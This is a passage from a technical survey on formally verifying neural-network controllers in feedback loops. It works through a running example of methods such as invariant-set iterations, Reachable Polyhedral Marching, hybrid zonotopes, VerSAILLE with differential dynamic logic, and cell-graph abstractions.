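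Another remedy is to require a stronger property than invariance. A set S is *λ-contractive*, for some λ below 1, if every successor of a state in S lies in λS, which is S scaled by λ about the origin. A tool can run the iteration with λΩ_k instead of Ω_k as the target and stop as soon as an iterate passes the ordinary invariance check. With λ = 0.99, the half-widths in the example fall towards 4.286 instead of 4.5, and the set with the seventh half-width, 4.472, is invariant. The 1 per cent slack has the same effect as the fixed extra cut of 0.05 in the shrinking search.

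Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, give two approximations of the largest set for plants whose input is free. One lies inside the largest set. The other contains it and fits it as closely as the user wants, but allows an arbitrarily small violation of the constraints. Such a tolerance would not help in the running example, where the controller is fixed, because a steady disturbance makes the state grow without bound from any start above 4.5, rather than only slightly exceed 5.

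### Where the loop settles

The computation of the minimal set runs forward from the steady state. Let F₀ contain only that state, and let F_{k+1} contain every successor of a state in F_k. In the example, the half-widths from F₁ onward are 0.1, 0.12, 0.124, 0.1248 and so on, approaching 0.125. None of these sets is invariant, because the disturbance can push some states slightly outside each one. Trodden (2015) notes in *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* that the minimal set generally cannot be found in finitely many steps, even for linear loops.

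The remedy is to enlarge one of the sets F_k. The amount must be chosen carefully, because a set that contains the minimal invariant set need not be invariant itself. Ong and Gilbert show in *Outer Approximations of The Minimal Disturbance Invariant Set* that the smallest enlargement that covers the minimal set is not always invariant. They then use the largest invariant set inside an enlarged F_k.

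A rule from Raković, Kerrigan and colleagues' *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set* (2005) gives invariance directly for a linear loop x⁺ = Ax + w, with w in a convex set W around the origin. Write ⊕ for the set of all sums of one element from each set. After s steps from the origin, the reachable set is

F_s = W ⊕ AW ⊕ … ⊕ A^{s−1}W.

If A^sW ⊆ ζW for some ζ below 1, then F_s/(1 − ζ) is robustly invariant and contains the minimal set, as Raković, Mayne and colleagues restate in *Optimized Robust Control Invariant Sets for Constrained Linear Discrete-Time Systems*.

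To prove this, let c = 1/(1 − ζ). One step turns the terms cW, cAW, …, cA^{s−1}W of cF_s into cAW, cA²W, …, cA^sW and adds W. The only new term, cA^sW, is contained in cζW, so its sum with the added W is contained in (cζ + 1)W = cW. Since cW was the only missing term, the result lies in cF_s.

Near the origin, the running example is linear with A = 0.2. With s = 1 and ζ = 0.2, the rule gives a half-width of 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125, which is exact because AW is a scaled copy of W. The rule usually overestimates the minimal set. For the spiralling loop from the previous section, x⁺ = 0.5x + y and y⁺ = −0.4x + 0.3y, with a disturbance of up to 0.1 in each coordinate, the minimal set extends about 0.60 from the origin in the x direction.

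| s | Smallest ζ | Extent of the certified set in x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | no result |
| 2 | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.485 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.226 | 0.63 |

Increasing s from 2 to 3 adds one term and makes the certified set more than seven times narrower. Larger values of s bring it closer to the minimal set but also give it more facets.

Trodden instead fixes the facet directions and finds the smallest invariant polytope with those directions by solving a single linear program. This works even though the offsets that make a polytope invariant generally form a non-convex set. The method fails if no polytope with the chosen directions is invariant, as is the case for boxes in the spiralling loop.

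Both methods assume one matrix A, but a neural feedback loop has a different matrix in each affine region. *On the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, by Kouramas, Raković and colleagues, allows the loop to switch between several matrices, provided the undisturbed loop is stable under every switching sequence. The full running example fails this condition because one of its slopes is 1.2, so the method covers only the region around the origin.

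*Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) considers linear plants whose matrices can vary within stated bounds. It starts from a conventional controller that makes a known polytope contractive and a ReLU network trained to imitate that controller. A mixed-integer program computes the exact maximum difference between the two controllers. If that difference is small enough, every trajectory that starts in the polytope under the network's control ends up in a smaller copy of the polytope and stays there.

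In the running example, the conventional controller u = −x shrinks the state fivefold at each step, and a network whose output differs from it by at most 0.05 adds at most 0.05 to the state per step. Without disturbance, the state therefore settles within 0.0625 of the origin, the same offset found in the discussion of margins. In general the bound is cautious, because it assumes that the worst error occurs at every step in the same direction. It also needs a suitable conventional controller for comparison, which is easier to design for a linear plant than for a nonlinear one.

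### Pre-images through a ReLU network

If the plant is affine and the network uses ReLU, the loop follows one rule x⁺ = C_j x + d_j + w in each affine region P_j. The states in P_j that move into a polytope Hx ≤ h under every disturbance satisfy

H_i(C_j x + d_j) ≤ h_i − max H_i w for every facet i,

with the maximum over all w within the bound. These inequalities and those of P_j describe another polytope. The pre-image of one polytope is therefore a union of polytopes, at most one for each region. In the next round, the pre-image of each of these may again have a piece in every region. Without merging, R regions can turn m polytopes into R·m.

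Disturbances complicate the computation further when the target is a union of polytopes. If the possible next states fill the interval [0.9, 1.1], they lie in [0, 1] ∪ [1, 2] but in neither interval alone, so tightening each polytope separately would wrongly reject the state. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* describes how to avoid this by collecting all pairs of state and disturbance that lead outside the union, then removing every state that appears in such a pair. This requires set differences and projections, both of which can multiply the number of polytopes again. *Computation of invariant sets for piecewise affine discrete time systems* (Raković, Grieder and colleagues, 2004) studied piecewise affine systems with bounded disturbances long before anyone obtained such systems from trained networks.

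### Reachable Polyhedral Marching

RPM first has to find the affine regions, which the network's weights define only implicitly. It walks from each region to its neighbours:

1. evaluate the network at some state and record which neurons are active;
2. with this pattern fixed, write each neuron's condition as a linear inequality in the state, and the whole network as one affine formula;
3. use linear programs to discard the inequalities that the others imply, which leaves the region's facets;
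4. for each facet, determine the pattern on the other side and put it on a list unless it is already known;
5. take the next pattern from the list and return to the second operation, until the list is empty.

In the running example, the walk can start at x = 0, in the region [−1, 1], where the neuron with input x + 1 is active and the one with input x − 1 is not. Crossing x = 1 activates the second neuron, and crossing x = −1 deactivates the first. The list is empty after three regions because the fourth combination of the two neurons never occurs. In deeper networks, crossing one facet can flip several neurons at once, and RPM includes a theorem that identifies them.

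Methods that work layer by layer, like that of Jouret and colleagues, have no finished regions until the last layer. RPM finishes one region at a time, so it can stop at the first violation. On two aircraft collision-avoidance networks that violate a specified property, it found an unsafe input in 0.01 seconds, while three other tools took between 0.7 and 6.7 seconds. On two networks that satisfy the property, it had to visit every region and took about twice as long as the fastest other tool. These tests covered only the networks, without a plant.

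To find the small invariant set it will grow, RPM solves x = C_j x + d_j in every region. A solution inside its region is a resting point of the loop, and it is stable if all eigenvalues of C_j have magnitude below 1. In the undisturbed running example, the middle region has a stable resting point at 0. The outer regions have resting points at 5 and −5, which are unstable because the slope there is 1.2. Standard methods for linear systems give an invariant polytope around a stable resting point, and RPM scales this polytope until it fits inside the point's region. The backward step then enlarges the polytope. After every round, the resulting set is invariant and is also a *region of attraction*, meaning that every trajectory that starts in it converges to the resting point.

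The growth is much faster if the loop is a *homeomorphism*, meaning that no two states have the same successor, every state has a predecessor, and the inverse map is continuous. The pre-image of a connected set is then connected, so RPM only needs to visit neighbours of regions that already contribute to it. A sufficient test compares the signs of certain determinants across all matrices C_j. In one dimension the determinants are the slopes, and the running example passes because 0.2 and 1.2 are both positive. Several learned systems also passed without being trained for this property.

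| System | What the networks represent | Affine regions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | plant without a controller | 248 | region of attraction over up to 30 steps |
| Pendulum | plant with freely chosen torque | 217 | control-invariant set of 958 polyhedra |
| Taxiing aircraft | camera image, controller and plant | 93,298 | two regions of attraction over 51 steps, 13,805 polyhedra in all |

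For the oscillator, taking ten steps together raises the number of regions from 248 to 33,946. Because the model is a homeomorphism, RPM had to visit only 2,735 of them, which took 1 minute instead of 16.

For the pendulum, the shrinking iteration did stop, after 61 rounds and 10 hours. The resulting set has three separate pieces, so no single convex polytope could represent it. Because the torque is free, the result is about the plant, not a particular controller.

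Only the taxiing aircraft is a neural feedback loop with a given controller. The controller is a network that steers the aircraft using images from a wing-mounted camera. A second network imitates the camera by computing an image from the aircraft's distance to the centreline and its heading error, and a third models the motion. Together, the three form one ReLU network with just two state variables. Listing its regions took 44 hours. The loop has two stable resting points and an unstable one, so RPM grew a separate set around each stable point. It merged polyhedra after every round to keep their number down.

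Every trajectory of the model that starts in one of the two sets converges and stays within 5 metres of the centreline and 15 degrees of the right heading. The guarantee holds for unlimited time, and growing the sets for more than 51 steps might extend it to more starting states. But all three networks are learned, and the computation doesn't include disturbances or bound how far the camera and motion models differ from the real aircraft.

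All three systems have two state variables. As a rule of thumb, according to *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, a network with N neurons and n inputs has about Nⁿ regions. A network with 100 neurons would therefore have about 10,000 regions with two inputs but a trillion with six, which makes an exact list of regions infeasible for most plants.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A *hybrid zonotope* represents a union of convex pieces without listing them. It is a zonotope in which some coefficients may only be −1 or 1 and linear equations link the coefficients. Each choice of the binary coefficients gives one convex piece, so b binary coefficients can describe up to 2^b pieces. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) uses the fact that such sets are exactly the finite unions of zonotopes with linear equations on their coefficients.

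*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) represents a network of n neurons with 4n continuous coefficients, n binary coefficients and 3n equations. For the controller in the running example, these numbers are 8, 2 and 6. Each further step of the loop adds another copy of the network, so 20 steps need about 40 binary coefficients instead of an explicit list of pieces. Checking a property of the set, such as whether it is empty, is still difficult because it requires a search over the binary coefficients. Comparing Ω_{k+1} with Ω_k is even harder because it requires checking whether one union of polytopes covers another.

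*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) computes exactly which states of a loop with a ReLU controller reach a given target within a finite number of steps. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) extends the approach to nonlinear plants. If the target is the set of all unsafe states, the states that cannot reach it within k steps are those in Ω_k. Computing Ω_k exactly therefore gives an outer bound on the maximal invariant set, as the half-widths 4.917 and 4.847 did.

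*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) estimates the set of states that lead to an obstacle instead of computing it exactly. If the estimate contains all such states, every trajectory that starts outside it avoids the obstacle for the k steps analysed. The method can succeed where forward analysis fails, for instance when trajectories from one starting region pass an obstacle on both sides and a single convex set around them covers the obstacle. Whether the set is exact or estimated, the guarantee covers only k steps unless a further backward step adds no new states, in which case the states outside the set form an invariant set.

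## Proving the set first and checking the network against it

The searches described so far start from a finished network and look for a set that it keeps invariant. The analyst can instead start by finding a control-invariant set using only the plant model, and work out, for each state in the set, which inputs keep the next state inside it. The analyst then verifies that the network's output is always one of those inputs.

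### The running example in reverse

In the running example the plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.1, and the interval [−4.5, 4.5] is control-invariant. The disturbance can add 0.1 in either direction, so an input keeps the next state in this interval exactly when

|1.2x + u| ≤ 4.4.

| State x | Permitted inputs | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −1 |
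| 3.5 | −1 to 0.2 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 to −0.4 | −1 |
| 4.5 | only −1 | −1 |

For x between −2.83 and 2.83, every input the actuator can produce satisfies the condition. For x from 1 to 4.5, the network u = −clip(x, −1, 1) outputs −1, so the next state 1.2x − 1 is at most 4.4, which it reaches only at x = 4.5. The same holds by symmetry for negative x, so the network satisfies the condition everywhere in [−4.5, 4.5] and the set is invariant under its control.

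The condition contains only the state and the input, so a network verifier can check it without a plant model. It is a bridge like those of Zhou and Tripakis, but the analyst derives it from the plant alone, before anyone chooses a network. If the analyst computes the condition exactly, a network satisfies it if and only if the network keeps this particular set invariant.

Proving the set first saves work when the plant moves continuously between readings or follows nonlinear equations, but not when the plant is as simple as this one. For the more complex plants, the proof about the plant is the hard part. It holds for every network that passes the check, so after retraining, only the network check has to run again.

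The drawback is that the analyst chooses the set without knowing the network. Suppose a weaker network outputs −0.9·clip(x, −1, 1). It keeps [−4, 4] invariant, which is enough for a loop that starts in [−1, 1]. But it fails the check because it outputs −0.9 at x = 4.5, where only −1 is permitted. It would have passed if the analyst had chosen [−4, 4], for which the condition is |1.2x + u| ≤ 3.9. However, the smaller set is more restrictive at some states. At x = 3, for example, it permits inputs only up to 0.3, compared with 0.8 for the larger set.

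### A plant proof in differential dynamic logic

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this order of work into a general method called VerSAILLE. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving properties of programs that combine computation with physical motion. Its programs can contain assignments, tests, free choices, loops and differential equations. A typical statement has the form

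φ → [(controller; plant)*] ψ,

which means that if φ holds at the start, ψ holds after any number of rounds of control and motion. The plant's differential equation may stop at any moment before the next reading is due, so a proof of ψ also covers the motion between readings.

The controller in this statement is a *control envelope*, a rule that permits several actions in each state without choosing among them. An analyst proves the statement in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, using a set of states that every permitted action keeps the system inside. VerSAILLE can also reuse published proofs from control theory.

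The worked example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. The state consists of the gap p and its rate of change v, which is negative while the cars approach each other. At least every T = 0.1 seconds, the controller chooses a, the rate at which v changes, from the range −B to B, where B = 100. (Teuber and colleagues use opposite signs for a in the model and in the resulting condition; here, positive values of a open the gap.) The specification requires p > 0.

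Full braking from v uses up v²/(2B) of the gap, so the invariant set consists of the states with

p > 0 and v² < 2Bp.

Full braking preserves this set because the rate of change of v² − 2Bp is then 2vB − 2Bv = 0. The published version uses ≤ instead of <, but if v² = 2Bp and the cars are approaching, full braking closes the gap to exactly zero.

The envelope always permits full braking. It permits a weaker action if the gap stays positive for the next T seconds and the car could still brake in time afterwards:

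p + vT + aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B).

For example, take p = 5 and v = −25. Under full braking, the stopping distance is 3.125, which is less than the gap of 5, so the state is in the invariant set. Coasting with a = 0 for 0.1 seconds would leave a gap of only 2.5, which is too short to stop from the same speed. The envelope therefore excludes a = 0 and allows only values above about 21.6.

### From the envelope to a condition on the network

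ModelPlex, a tool designed to produce monitors that check a controller while it runs, translates the envelope into a formula relating the current state to the chosen action. Teuber and colleagues instead give this formula to a network verifier, which must show that the network's output satisfies the formula for every state in the invariant set.

If the check succeeds, the envelope's guarantee extends to the network by induction. From any state in the invariant set, the network outputs a permitted action, and the proof about the plant shows that the motion stays safe and that the state is in the set again at the next reading. The theorem covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid as well as ReLU, but the published tool, N3V, handles only ReLU networks.

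The user can also restrict the check to the range of values on which the network was trained. The guarantee then covers only trajectories that stay in that range. In the car example, the range is 0 ≤ p ≤ 100 and −200 ≤ v ≤ 200. If the rear car falls more than 100 behind, the proof no longer applies, even though a large gap is harmless in itself.

### Handling the nonlinear terms

The car's condition contains v² and a², but most network verifiers accept only linear inequalities. They also require a fixed logical format, whereas these conditions mix "and" and "or" freely. Teuber and colleagues bridge the gap with a procedure called Mosaic:

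1. enclose each nonlinear term between piecewise linear functions over the whole range of values;
2. divide the input space into regions that do not overlap, and collect all the unsafe outputs for each region into one linear query;
3. run an exact ReLU verifier, nnenum, on each query, and for every violation found, record the surrounding polytope of inputs on which the network is affine;
4. substitute that affine formula for the network and ask the SMT solver Z3 whether the polytope contains a violation of the original nonlinear condition.

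The fourth operation discards false alarms caused by the linear enclosure. It remains manageable because the network is now a linear formula and the only variables left are the controller's few inputs. If every solver call finishes, the procedure reports a violation exactly when one exists. It can also list every region of the state space where the network breaks the condition.

Grouping the unsafe outputs by input region reduces the number of queries. For one aircraft network, listing every combination of linear constraints would give up to 39 trillion cases, while Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

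### Cars, an airship and aircraft

For the car, Teuber and colleagues trained a small network with two layers of 64 neurons and a larger one with four layers of 64. With the coarsest piecewise enclosure, checking them took 47 and 87 seconds. The small network passed. The larger one chose a forbidden action on about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of these choices led to crashes, including one from near p = 5 and v = −25. The team retrained it twice, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. Checking the retrained network took 124 seconds, and it passed except where p was below 0.08 and v was between −2 and 0.1, so it still needs an emergency brake for those states.

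They then tried four finite-horizon tools on 0.009 per cent of the same state space. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds of computation to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. The comparison is uneven because N3V started from an invariant set and a finished proof about the plant, which the other tools lacked in this test. In a second test, they used NNV to try to show that no trajectory leaves the invariant set. NNV does not support the curved boundary, so they approximated the set and left out states near its edge. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" even the version of the larger network from before retraining, because the omitted states were the ones most likely to fail.

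The second controller steers an airship around obstacles in a wind that varies within known limits. After 1.4 million training steps, it completed a test run of 30,000 steps without a crash. In 4.1 hours, the check nevertheless found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space and confirmed violations in 72 regions. The test run drew the wind at random, which very rarely produces the dangerous sequences of gusts, but a guarantee against every permitted disturbance must cover them too.

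The largest study concerns networks that issue advisories to climb or descend so that a pilot can avoid another aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advisory determines which network is used. The envelope and its proof come from earlier work on this collision-avoidance system. The check covered intruding aircraft in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below, between 6 and 40 seconds before a possible collision.

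| Previous advisory | Result | Violating regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
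| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

An envelope can forbid a harmless action, so a violation alone does not prove that a collision follows. But Teuber and colleagues also found trajectories that end in a near mid-air collision. In one, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb and advises a descent, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

The two passes are limited. They exclude the advisory "clear of conflict", which gives the pilot no instruction, and both networks produced violations with intruders that climb or descend. Each advisory also determines which network acts next, so guaranteeing the whole loop's safety for unlimited time requires every network that can take over to pass as well.

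These networks, with 270 ReLUs each, were the largest the tool had verified. Its exact method was necessary for the "do not climb" network, where the linear enclosure alone raised false alarms that only the final solver step could rule out.

### Comparing the network with a trusted controller

Engineers often train a network to replace a controller that is reliable but too slow. A common example is *model predictive control*, which solves an optimisation problem at each reading to plan several steps ahead, then applies only the first input of the plan. Engineers can use the slow controller as the reference when they check the network.

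In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) put the network and the predictive controller into one mixed-integer program and compute the largest difference between their outputs. They use the usual ReLU encoding for the network. The predictive controller can also be encoded if the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic, because its plan is optimal when certain linear equations hold and each constraint is either exactly met or has no influence on the solution. A binary variable can represent which of these two cases applies to a constraint.

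Some predictive controllers are proven to tolerate every disturbance in a stated set. If the network's output never differs from the predictive controller's by more than this set allows, the proof also covers the network. Fabiani and Goulart use the largest difference in a similar way for plants with uncertain matrices.

In the running example, such a comparison certifies fewer intervals than the network actually keeps invariant. Let the trusted controller be −clip(1.2x, −1, 1), which cancels the plant's motion completely near the origin. The network −clip(x, −1, 1) differs from it by at most 0.167, at x = 0.83. The proof treats this difference as an extra disturbance that could occur in any state, even though the two controllers agree exactly beyond |x| = 1. This raises the bound on the total disturbance from 0.1 to 0.267. The trusted controller keeps intervals with half-widths from 0.267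 to 3.67 invariant against a disturbance of that size, so the comparison certifies only those intervals for the network. The network actually keeps every interval with a half-width from 0.125 to 4.5 invariant.

Schwan and colleagues therefore also give a sufficient condition for stability that does not use the worst-case error, and check it with a mixed-integer *quadratic* program. In their tests, it certified networks that an earlier method could not. That method combined the worst-case error with a bound on how quickly the network's output can change. Checking the new condition takes more computation, because mixed-integer quadratic programs are generally harder to solve than mixed-integer linear ones. They use further mixed-integer linear programs to compute inner and outer approximations of the region from which the network stabilises the plant. Their case study is a DC-DC power converter,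 whose controller must compute each input within a tiny fraction of a second, which leaves little time for solving optimisation problems.

### When the plant model is itself a network

Some plants have no reliable equations, so engineers train a network on recorded data to predict the next state from the current state and input. An analyst who wants to start from a control-invariant set must then compute it using this network as the model of the plant.

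Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, do this for ReLU models, using sets made of boxes. Their algorithm is a form of the shrinking iteration. In each round it keeps a box if a single input takes every state in the box into the current set. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and tries again, discarding any box that still fails at the smallest permitted size. If any boxes remain when a round changes nothing, they form a control-invariant set.

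Requiring the same input throughout a box makes the test manageable, but it is stricter than control invariance. Without the disturbance, the plant in the running example can stay in [−5, 5] forever. No single input keeps every state in that interval, because any fixed u maps it to an interval of length 12. Splitting it into two boxes is enough, since u = −1 maps [0, 5] to [−1, 5] and u = 1 maps [−5, 0] to [−5, 1].

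Li and colleagues search for the common input with a mixed-integer program that tracks an interval for every neuron. These intervals depend on the unknown input. Each neuron has three possible cases instead of two: inactive on the whole box, active on the whole box, or active on only part of it. To keep the next states in a union of boxes, the program requires them to avoid every gap by lying entirely to one side of it in at least one coordinate. Interval bounds can be loose, so a box can fail even though a suitable input exists. Cutting the box may help.

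The algorithm always stops, because every round except the last removes at least one of finitely many smallest boxes. However, the number of these boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The size of each mixed-integer program grows only linearly with the number of neurons in the model, although its solving time can grow much faster.

### Keeping a predictive controller from running into a dead end

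A control-invariant set can be used directly in predictive control, with no trained controller. A predictive controller may find a safe plan now but have none a few steps later. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u with |u| ≤ 0.8, and the controller looks one step ahead and requires only |x| ≤ 5. From x = 4.5, it can move the state to 4.6, then to 4.72 and 4.864, but from there even the strongest input leads to 5.04, so the optimisation problem no longer has a solution.

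Engineers call a controller *recursively feasible* if a solution at one reading guarantees a solution at the next. Li and colleagues obtain this property by requiring the predicted states to lie in a control-invariant set instead of just the safe set. From any state in that set, some input keeps the next state in the set, so a complete plan always exists. In the example, the largest such set is [−4, 4]. The controller would find no plan from a start at 4.5, where failure is already unavoidable, but would find one at every step from a start at 4.

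The formulation encodes the learned model once for each step of the planning horizon, so the number of binary variables grows in proportion to the horizon and the size of the network. The controller must solve this program while the plant is running. It can start each solve from the previous solution, and if the solver fails, it can fall back on the inputs found while constructing the set.

### Bounds on the largest control-invariant set

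Ye and colleagues use bound propagation instead of mixed-integer programs to bound the learned part of the plant, so their method also accepts smooth activation functions. The plant model can also be a known equation with a network added as a correction. The inputs that the method certifies for a whole box form a finite union of polytopes. A verifier could later check a finished controller by bounding its output on each box and testing whether the bound lies within the certified inputs for that box.

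Their method also approximates the set from the outside, by marking a box as lost if, for every available input, all its next states leave the permitted region or land in boxes already marked as lost. Once the modelled plant is in such a box, no controller can keep it safe forever. A vendor's claim that a loop can safely start there is therefore wrong for this model, whatever the network does. The boundary of the largest control-invariant set lies in the undecided region between the certified boxes and the lost ones.

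Both test plants have two state variables. The first is a car that must keep to its lane, modeled entirely by a ReLU network with hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons. The second is a point with two control inputs that moves through a turbulent flow, and a tanh network with three layers of 256 neurons describes the flow. The times cover only the certified inner set.

| Plant | Divisions per axis | Time for the inner set |
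|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, steering up to 5° | 32 | 0.35 s |
| Lane keeping, steering up to 5° | 1,024 | 3.81 s |
| Lane keeping, steering up to 10° | 32 | 0.22 s |
| Lane keeping, steering up to 10° | 1,024 | 0.86 s |
| Turbulent flow | 1,024 | 79.5 s |
| Turbulent flow | 2,048 | 245.1 s |
| Turbulent flow | 4,096 | 2,056.3 s |

Ye and colleagues show in plots that the undecided region shrinks as the boxes get smaller, but they don't report its area. They leave quantifying the approximation errors to future work. Computation time limits how far the region can shrink. The last doubling of the resolution for the flow multiplied the time by more than eight, even though these problems are only two-dimensional.

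Another limit is that the sets are control-invariant for the learned model but not necessarily for the real plant, because neither Ye and colleagues nor Li and colleagues include a disturbance that could cover the model's error. For the flow, the reported mean squared error corresponds to a typical velocity error of about 0.019, which shifts the predicted position by about 0.0004 per step, while the smallest boxes are 0.0015 wide. For lane keeping, the typical error per step is about half the width of the smallest box, and the largest errors may be much greater. In the running example, [−5, 5] is control-invariant when the model is exact, but if each prediction can be off by 0.1, the set shrinks to [−4.5, 4.5].

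## Dividing the state space into cells and analysing the graph

Li, Wei and colleagues build control-invariant sets out of boxes, and for each box they have to find an input that keeps the state in the set. In a neural feedback loop, the network determines the input, so a tool only has to compute where the states in each box can go. It can record these transitions in a graph and obtain an invariant set by deleting nodes.

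### The construction

The tool proceeds as follows:

1. fill the safe set with finitely many boxes, called *cells*;
2. bound the network's output on each cell, and from this the next state;
3. draw an edge from the cell to every cell that this bound touches, and to an extra node called "outside" if the bound extends beyond the cells;
4. remove every cell with an edge to "outside";
5. remove every cell with an edge to a removed cell, and repeat until nothing changes.

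The graph is a *finite-state abstraction* of the loop, and the surviving cells together form an invariant set. If a state x is in a surviving cell c, the next state lies within the bound computed for c. That bound stays within the region covered by the cells, because otherwise the tool would have removed c. The next state therefore lies in a cell to which c has an edge. That cell must also have survived, because removing it would have led the tool to remove c. So one step takes x to a surviving cell under any allowed disturbance.

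Like the algorithm of Li, Wei and colleagues, the procedure always ends. It also keeps as many cells as the graph allows, because it never removes a cell from a group whose edges all stay within the group. If no cells remain, the tool has proved nothing.

### The running example with unit cells

For x⁺ = 1.2x − clip(x, −1, 1) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, ten cells of width 1 fill the safe set [−5, 5]. The five on the positive side are:

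| Cell | Bound on the next state | Edges to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [−0.1, 0.3] | [−1, 0], [0, 1] | stays |
| [1, 2] | [0.1, 1.5] | [0, 1], [1, 2] | stays |
| [2, 3] | [1.3, 2.7] | [1, 2], [2, 3] | stays |
| [3, 4] | [2.5, 3.9] | [2, 3], [3, 4] | stays |
| [4, 5] | [3.7, 5.1] | [3, 4], [4, 5], outside | removed |

The same happens on the negative side. No remaining cell has an edge to a removed one, so the tool stops and certifies [−4, 4], which is 8/9 of the largest invariant set, [−4.5, 4.5]. Starting states between 4 and 4.5 are also safe for all time, but the tool excludes them because they share a cell with the state 5.

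With cells of width 0.1, the tool first removes the cell [4.9, 5], then [4.8, 4.9], and so on down to [4.4, 4.5], whose bound just touches the removed cell above it. The tool then certifies [−4.4, 4.4]. With exact sets, the same shrinking iteration never ended.

### Searching forward instead

A forward search starts with the cells that meet the initial set and follows edges to add new cells until there are none left to add. If it never reaches "outside", the collected cells form an invariant set. In the example, a search from [0, 1] collects only [0, 1] and [−1, 0], so the tool has to bound the network on two cells instead of ten.

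On the same graph, the two methods give the same result for any starting cell. A cell survives the removals exactly when no path leads from it to "outside", and the forward search looks for such a path. Removing cells checks every possible starting cell at once, but searching forward takes less work when the loop starts in a small region and stays near it.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, use a variant that keeps only the cells reachable at the current step and stops when two successive steps give the same cells. They warn that this may never happen, because the set of reachable cells can cycle. A full cycle of safe cells would still prove safety, since no new cells can follow it. Keeping all the cells reached so far avoids the problem, because that set can only grow.

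### Cells and edges as the dimension grows

Both the number of cells and the number of edges per cell grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If the bound on the next state touches three cells along each axis, the counts are:

| State variables | Cells with 10 divisions per axis | Cells with 100 divisions per axis | Edges per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 3 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 9 |
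| 4 | 10,000 | 100 million | 81 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 trillion | 729 |

The removals require checking each edge only once. When the bounds are boxes, the tool can save memory by storing only the first and last cell that each box touches along each axis.

A narrower cell can also have more edges, because the disturbance does not shrink with the cells. In the outer part of the running example, the bound for a cell of width h has length 1.2h + 0.2, so it touches at most 3 cells when h = 1, 5 when h = 0.1 and 23 when h = 0.01.

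### False paths

A path in the graph need not correspond to any trajectory, because the bound on the next state may be too large. Even with exact bounds, a path can enter a cell at one state and continue from another.

For the loop that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and multiplies distances by 0.8, this can remove every cell, even though every trajectory that starts in [−0.88, 0.88]² stays safe forever. Let the safe set be [−1, 1]² and divide it into 16 squares of width 0.5. The analysis first removes the four corner squares, because (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.13), outside the safe set. It then removes the other eight squares along the border, because each contains states that move into a corner square. In one of them, the state (0.05, 1) moves to (−0.54, 0.59). Finally, it removes the central four, because a state such as (0.48, 0.48) moves to (0, 0.54), which lies in a square already removed.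 Yet the state (−0.54, 0.59) cannot leave the safe set in one step, because it is only 0.8 from the origin and a state must be at least 1.25 away to do so.

With 64 squares of width 0.25, the tool removes only the four corner squares. The other 60 fill 96 per cent of the largest invariant set. A result in which no cells remain may therefore mean only that the cells are too wide.

Once some cells have survived, the tool needs to split only the removed ones. The survivors' edges lead only to other survivors, so they remain safe however the rest are split. In the running example, splitting [4, 5] and [−5, −4] into quarters extends the certified interval to [−4.25, 4.25] with 16 cells in total, whereas using that width everywhere would take 40. Julian and Kochenderfer instead made the cells small from the start wherever the aircraft are close together.

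A sound graph needs edges that cover the transitions from every state in a cell, which requires a bound over the whole cell because checking a single state can miss some of them. In the running example, the centre of [4, 5] moves to a state between 4.3 and 4.5, so checking only the centre would suggest that the cell never leads outside. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), which verifies a network that lands an aircraft by camera, begins by computing each cell's transition from its centre, but notes that this accounts only for the action taken there.

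### A robot that steers by laser

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) applies the removal procedure to a robot that moves among straight-sided obstacles. The robot's neural network takes as input the distances that a laser scanner measures in several fixed directions. The map from position to laser readings is generally hard to handle because a beam can jump from one wall to another as the robot moves. The method therefore divides the floor into regions where each beam always hits the same wall. Within each region, the processed readings are an affine function of position.

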